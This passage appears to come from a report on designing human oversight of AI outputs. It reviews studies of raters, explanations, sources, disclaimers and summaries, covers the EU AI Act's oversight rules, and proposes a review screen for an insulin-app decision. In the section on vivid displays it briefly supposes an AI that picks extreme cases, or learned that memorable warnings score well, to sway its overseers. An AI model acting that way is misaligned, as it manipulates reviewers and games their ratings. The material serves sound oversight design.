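Raters should have to do the same amount of work whether they accept or reject an answer. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged one as wrong. These people flagged fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The requirement seems mainly to have made participants more reluctant to flag values. If a company asks for a reason only when a rater rejects an answer, some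 raters will accept answers to avoid writing. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them.

Paying raters for accuracy is not an easy substitute for good instructions. In the same experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. People's attitudes to AI mattered more. Those skeptical of it were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct values. The result doesn't show that companies should try to make their raters skeptical, because four of the seven values that counted were wrong, and constant suspicion does more harm when most outputs are right.

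### A draft instruction

The following instruction combines the parts of these methods that seem most useful. No one has tested it.

Instructions can ask raters to list the facts in each answer that bear on the request, then score correctness from those lists, giving the same score when the relevant facts are the same. For each vivid or personal detail, raters ask whether a careful reader would know less about the question without it. If so, they count it as a fact, even if the wording is emotional. If not, they ignore it and don't take points off for it. They score tone separately, and only if the request calls for a particular tone. Finally, they name in one sentence the fact that decided their correctness scores, or write "same facts".

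The third step is there to prevent coldness, because it tells raters not to punish a vivid answer. Suppose they have to score these two answers to the question of whether to release the insulin update:

| Plain | Vivid |
|---|---|
| Do not release the update yet. A new rounding rule sets some doses too high. In one test, the screen showed 12 units where the correct dose was 8, and the user lost consciousness. The rule would harm about 40 of 10,000 users. | Do not release the update yet. A new rounding rule sets some doses too high. In one test, the screen showed 12 units where the correct dose was 8, and the user's terrified son found her unconscious on the kitchen floor. The rule would harm about 40 of 10,000 users. |

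Both lists should contain the rounding rule, the 12 units instead of 8, the loss of consciousness and the rate of harm. The details about the son, his terror and the kitchen floor are irrelevant to whether to release the update, so the correctness scores should be equal. The request doesn't call for a particular tone, so the rater skips the fourth step.

Small changes to the content of the answers should change the scores. If the plain answer left out the two doses, the vivid one should score higher, because knowing the size of the error helps the manager judge the danger. If the vivid answer gave the rate as 400 of 10,000 but the test records showed 40, it should score lower.

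A trial could randomly assign raters to their usual instructions, a simple warning about emotional stories, or the draft. It would use many pairs like these, on different topics, with the plain and vivid versions in random order. The most useful measure is how often raters give the vivid answer the higher correctness score when it deserves one and when it doesn't. These hypothetical results show how the company could tell coldness from better judgment:

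| Type of pair | Usual instructions | Raters become colder | Raters judge better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Vivid answer has an extra relevant fact | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| Vivid answer has an error | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Only the second row differs between the two outcomes, so a trial without pairs of that kind could not show whether the instruction had worked. The trial would need at least 690 judgments of these pairs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 90%. It should also record how long each judgment takes, since listing the facts in every answer could easily double the time, and the company might get more from paying a second rater.

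## How should an oversight interface present cases and explanations?

Instructions only work if reviewers follow them. A company can also change the screen so that reviewers see the numbers before Maria's story, or don't see the AI system's prose at all.

A company should compare interface designs by the decisions reviewers make with them, rather than by which design reviewers find most helpful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard trivia questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. People rated from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Responses with only an explanation averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so people's satisfaction with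 them was no guide to correctness.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Rating of the justification for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. (People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.)

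The best design depends on how often the AI is right. When half of its answers are wrong, people decide correctly most often when they see only sources, 52.6% of the time compared with 51.5% for sources plus an explanation. If the same rates of agreement held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, adding the explanation would raise correct decisions from about 69% to 74%. People would also accept more of the AI's wrong answers, which could do more harm in a decision about an insulin dose than in a trivia question.

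Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, so an AI that cites misleading pages could do more harm.

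People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Kim and colleagues had not planned these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. Since people still accepted most of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, an interface could catch some contradictions for them. If the insulin warning said "40 of 10,000 users, or 4%", a short program could flag the mismatch, no matter how absorbing the story around it was.

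### Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work to show to people (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). To judge sentences written by Gemini, the fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

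The AI was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while individual human raters were correct 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was correct only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. It makes sense to send those sentences to people, and the researchers wanted to know what help those people should get.

Raters worked in ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time (p = .023). The raters who saw the results and quotations also did significantly better than those who saw the AI's verdict and confidence (p = .043) and those who saw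 a debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts (p = .003). No other selection led to significantly higher accuracy than working without help.

The verdict helped when it was right, and raters who saw it along with the reasoning and quotations were then correct about 85% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. The quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). The debate neither helped nor harmed. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it.

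The advantage of the quotations is not firmly established. Even if none of the nine displays made a difference, comparing each with the unaided group would have very roughly a one in five chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

The advantage also disappeared with practice. By a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference (p = .647), and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than they were alone (p = .004). A company should therefore retest its interface once its reviewers have experience.

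Practice may also explain part of the study's best result. When the AI labeled the sentences it was confident about and people shown quotations labeled the rest, 91.3% of the final labels were correct. When unaided raters replaced the people shown quotations, the figure was 89.3% with raters from the first round but 90.3% with raters from the last.

For a reviewer of the insulin update, the equivalent would be reading Maria's entry in the test records instead of the AI system's account of her evening. This would remove any drama the AI had added. But Jain and colleagues did not vary how vivid the material was, and a quotation can be as moving as an AI's account.

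### Disclaimers and highlighted doubt

Some developers leave the AI's answer as it is and add a signal that it might be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One version of the advice was plain, another ended with a reminder to verify the information, a third highlighted in red or pink the words with the highest model uncertainty, and a fourth gave the reasoning without stating the answer.

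These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice:

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only version with a significantly better ratio than plain advice (p = .04). Highlighting and leaving out the answer made people follow less of the wrong advice, but they seemed to follow less of the right advice too. This suggests that people became warier of advice in general more than they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

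This is weak evidence for disclaimers. Bo and colleagues tried three definitions of following the advice on the jar task, and no version improved the ratio under any of them. With twelve tests in all, a single p-value of .04 could easily be due to chance. People's final accuracy also did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers add that users may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

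Highlighting has another weakness with vivid text, because it marks improbable words rather than doubtful claims. A model might give "kitchen" and "bathroom" similar probabilities but assign a high probability to a wrong dose. The interface would then draw the reviewer's attention to the room instead of the dose.

People rated the plain advice as more accurate and more helpful than any other version, so a company that chose based on user satisfaction would have made no change.

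### Three displays aimed at vividness

None of these experiments varied the vividness of the AI's text. The three displays below target vividness directly, but these experiments did not test them, and the reasons for proposing them come from other settings.

Whenever the AI mentions Maria, the screen could show the base rate beside her case (the update harmed 40 of 10,000 test users). The earlier experiments on donations and medical choices suggest that this figure would weaken the story's influence but might not remove it. The figure should come from the test records, and the company should decide in advance whether it covers all users or only those on half-unit doses, so that the AI can't pick the more alarming one.

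The interface should show several randomly selected cases instead of one chosen by the AI. An AI system that aims to make its warning memorable, or has learned that memorable warnings score well, will tend to pick an extreme case. Random selection prevents this, but the company must decide whom to draw from. If it draws five users from all 10,000, there is a 98% chance that none of the five was harmed, and the manager might conclude that the update is safe. It would be better to draw from the 40 who were harmed and say so on the screen.

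Even then, a small sample can mislead. Suppose 4 of the 40 lost consciousness and the other 36 felt shaky or dizzy. About 72% of the time, three cases chosen at random would include nobody who lost consciousness. The screen therefore also needs a count of all 40 cases by severity, so that overseers can see how common each outcome is as well as what an overdose is like.

The interface could show a plain restatement before the original warning. The manager would first read "Hold the update, because a new rounding rule sets some doses too high", then open the full warning. This might make the story in the warning less influential. But if the restatement contains an error, the manager may read the original with that error in mind, because people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them.

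### Can a restatement be neutral?

A restatement could drop an important fact or add a slant. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this. They had four language models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to label each text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

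Summaries sometimes removed a text's tone and sometimes added one. On the interviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 13.1% of texts from positive or negative to neutral and 11.5% from neutral to positive or negative. On the reviews, the corresponding figures were 11.3% and 3.1%. Summaries rarely turned a positive text negative or a negative text positive. In about 6% of cases, they reflected the beginning of the text noticeably more than the middle. This could matter for the long insulin warning, which opens with Maria and gives the rate of harm near the end.

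These figures probably overstate the problem for a short restatement by a current model. GPT-3.5 and the three small open models in the study are several generations old, and the interviews and reviews could run to thousands of words, while the insulin warning has about sixty. Some of the changes may also be mistakes by the model that assigned the labels. But the 21.86% covers only changes of tone, so it would not include a summary that kept the tone but lost the dose. Alessa and colleagues also did not test whether the changes influenced readers.

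The objection is still strong enough to rule out replacing the original text. The full text should stay one click away. A company could reduce the risk by building the restatement from sentences copied from the warning and having a program check that it includes every number in the original. Before using the restatements widely, the company could check a sample for missing or added claims, as with matched pairs.

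### What European law requires

Interface design will soon be a legal question for some AI systems, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), this oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a company has met the Act's other requirements.

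The EU AI Act's legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide, adds that overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. It suggests that overriding the output should not require escalation.

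These rules do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An AI system that advises a manager about software releases might not count as high-risk, even if the insulin app does.

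An on-screen warning, which a company might use to meet the requirement on automation bias, can make overseers aware of the bias without protecting them from it. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI could be misleading, and the raters still followed wrong verdicts.

### How much can one reviewer do?

Extra panels also take time to read. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. At that pace, a reviewer would barely finish reading the long insulin warning.

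Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or concentrated on borderline cases. They also wanted to understand their responsibilities and how the AI reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to other reviewers. The workshops explored how people experience oversight, so they don't show that selective checking catches more errors. But they suggest that a company should save detailed screens for a few important decisions rather than add three panels to every routine output.

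Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest, a person can take over when the AI fails. At the second, the person notices errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, as in the DeepMind experiment. Reaching the first level does not guarantee the second, since a manager may be able to stop a release but not see a reason to.

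A person who reviews one output at a time will also miss some problems. The manager cannot tell from a single warning whether the AI always picks the most frightening case. Somebody who examines hundreds of warnings could check by comparing the AI's chosen cases with random ones. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and it can lead to retraining or redesigning the system. They also warn that oversight creates only an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but have no power to do so.

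### A screen for the insulin decision

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the current version of the app has a bug that harms 100 of 10,000 users, all of whom feel shaky or dizzy. The update fixes that bug but adds the rounding error. The manager could see the following, in this order:

| Part | What the manager sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Release the update, hold it, or order more tests? You can hold it without anyone's approval. | Gaube and colleagues on the power to intervene |
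| 2. Figures | **Current version:** harms 100 of 10,000 users; none lose consciousness. **Update:** harms 40 of 10,000; 4 lose consciousness. Link to the test records. | Links to sources tested by Kim and colleagues; base rates beside a case untested in these experiments |
| 3. Cases | Three of the 40 users harmed by the update, drawn at random, with the dose shown, the correct dose and the symptoms. | Untested in these experiments |
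| 4. First answer | Which option would you choose now? | Used for everyone by Bo and colleagues, so its own effect is unknown |
| 5. AI's advice | Hold the update, because a new rounding rule sets some doses too high. Button: read the full warning. Alert if its figures differ from the records. | Plain restatement and alert untested in these experiments |
| 6. Final answer | Choose again, and name the fact that decided it. | Same work for every option, as Beck and colleagues' results suggest |

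Maria's story and the remark about the manager's child appear only behind the button in part 5. Part 2 includes the fact that an overdose can leave someone unconscious, so a manager who never opens the full warning still learns it.

The screen also shows a tradeoff that the AI's warning left out. For every 10,000 users, releasing the update would spare 60 from harm but cause 4 to lose consciousness. A manager could reasonably hold the update because of those four. The manager could also ask engineers to fix the rounding rule first, which would avoid the tradeoff.

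The company should store both answers. If managers often change their minds in part 5, the cause could be the AI's recommendation or the wording of its warning. To separate the two, the company could open the full warning automatically for a random half of decisions and keep it closed until after the final answer for the rest. If the screen already shows every relevant fact in the warnings, the difference between the two halves would measure the effect of the wording.
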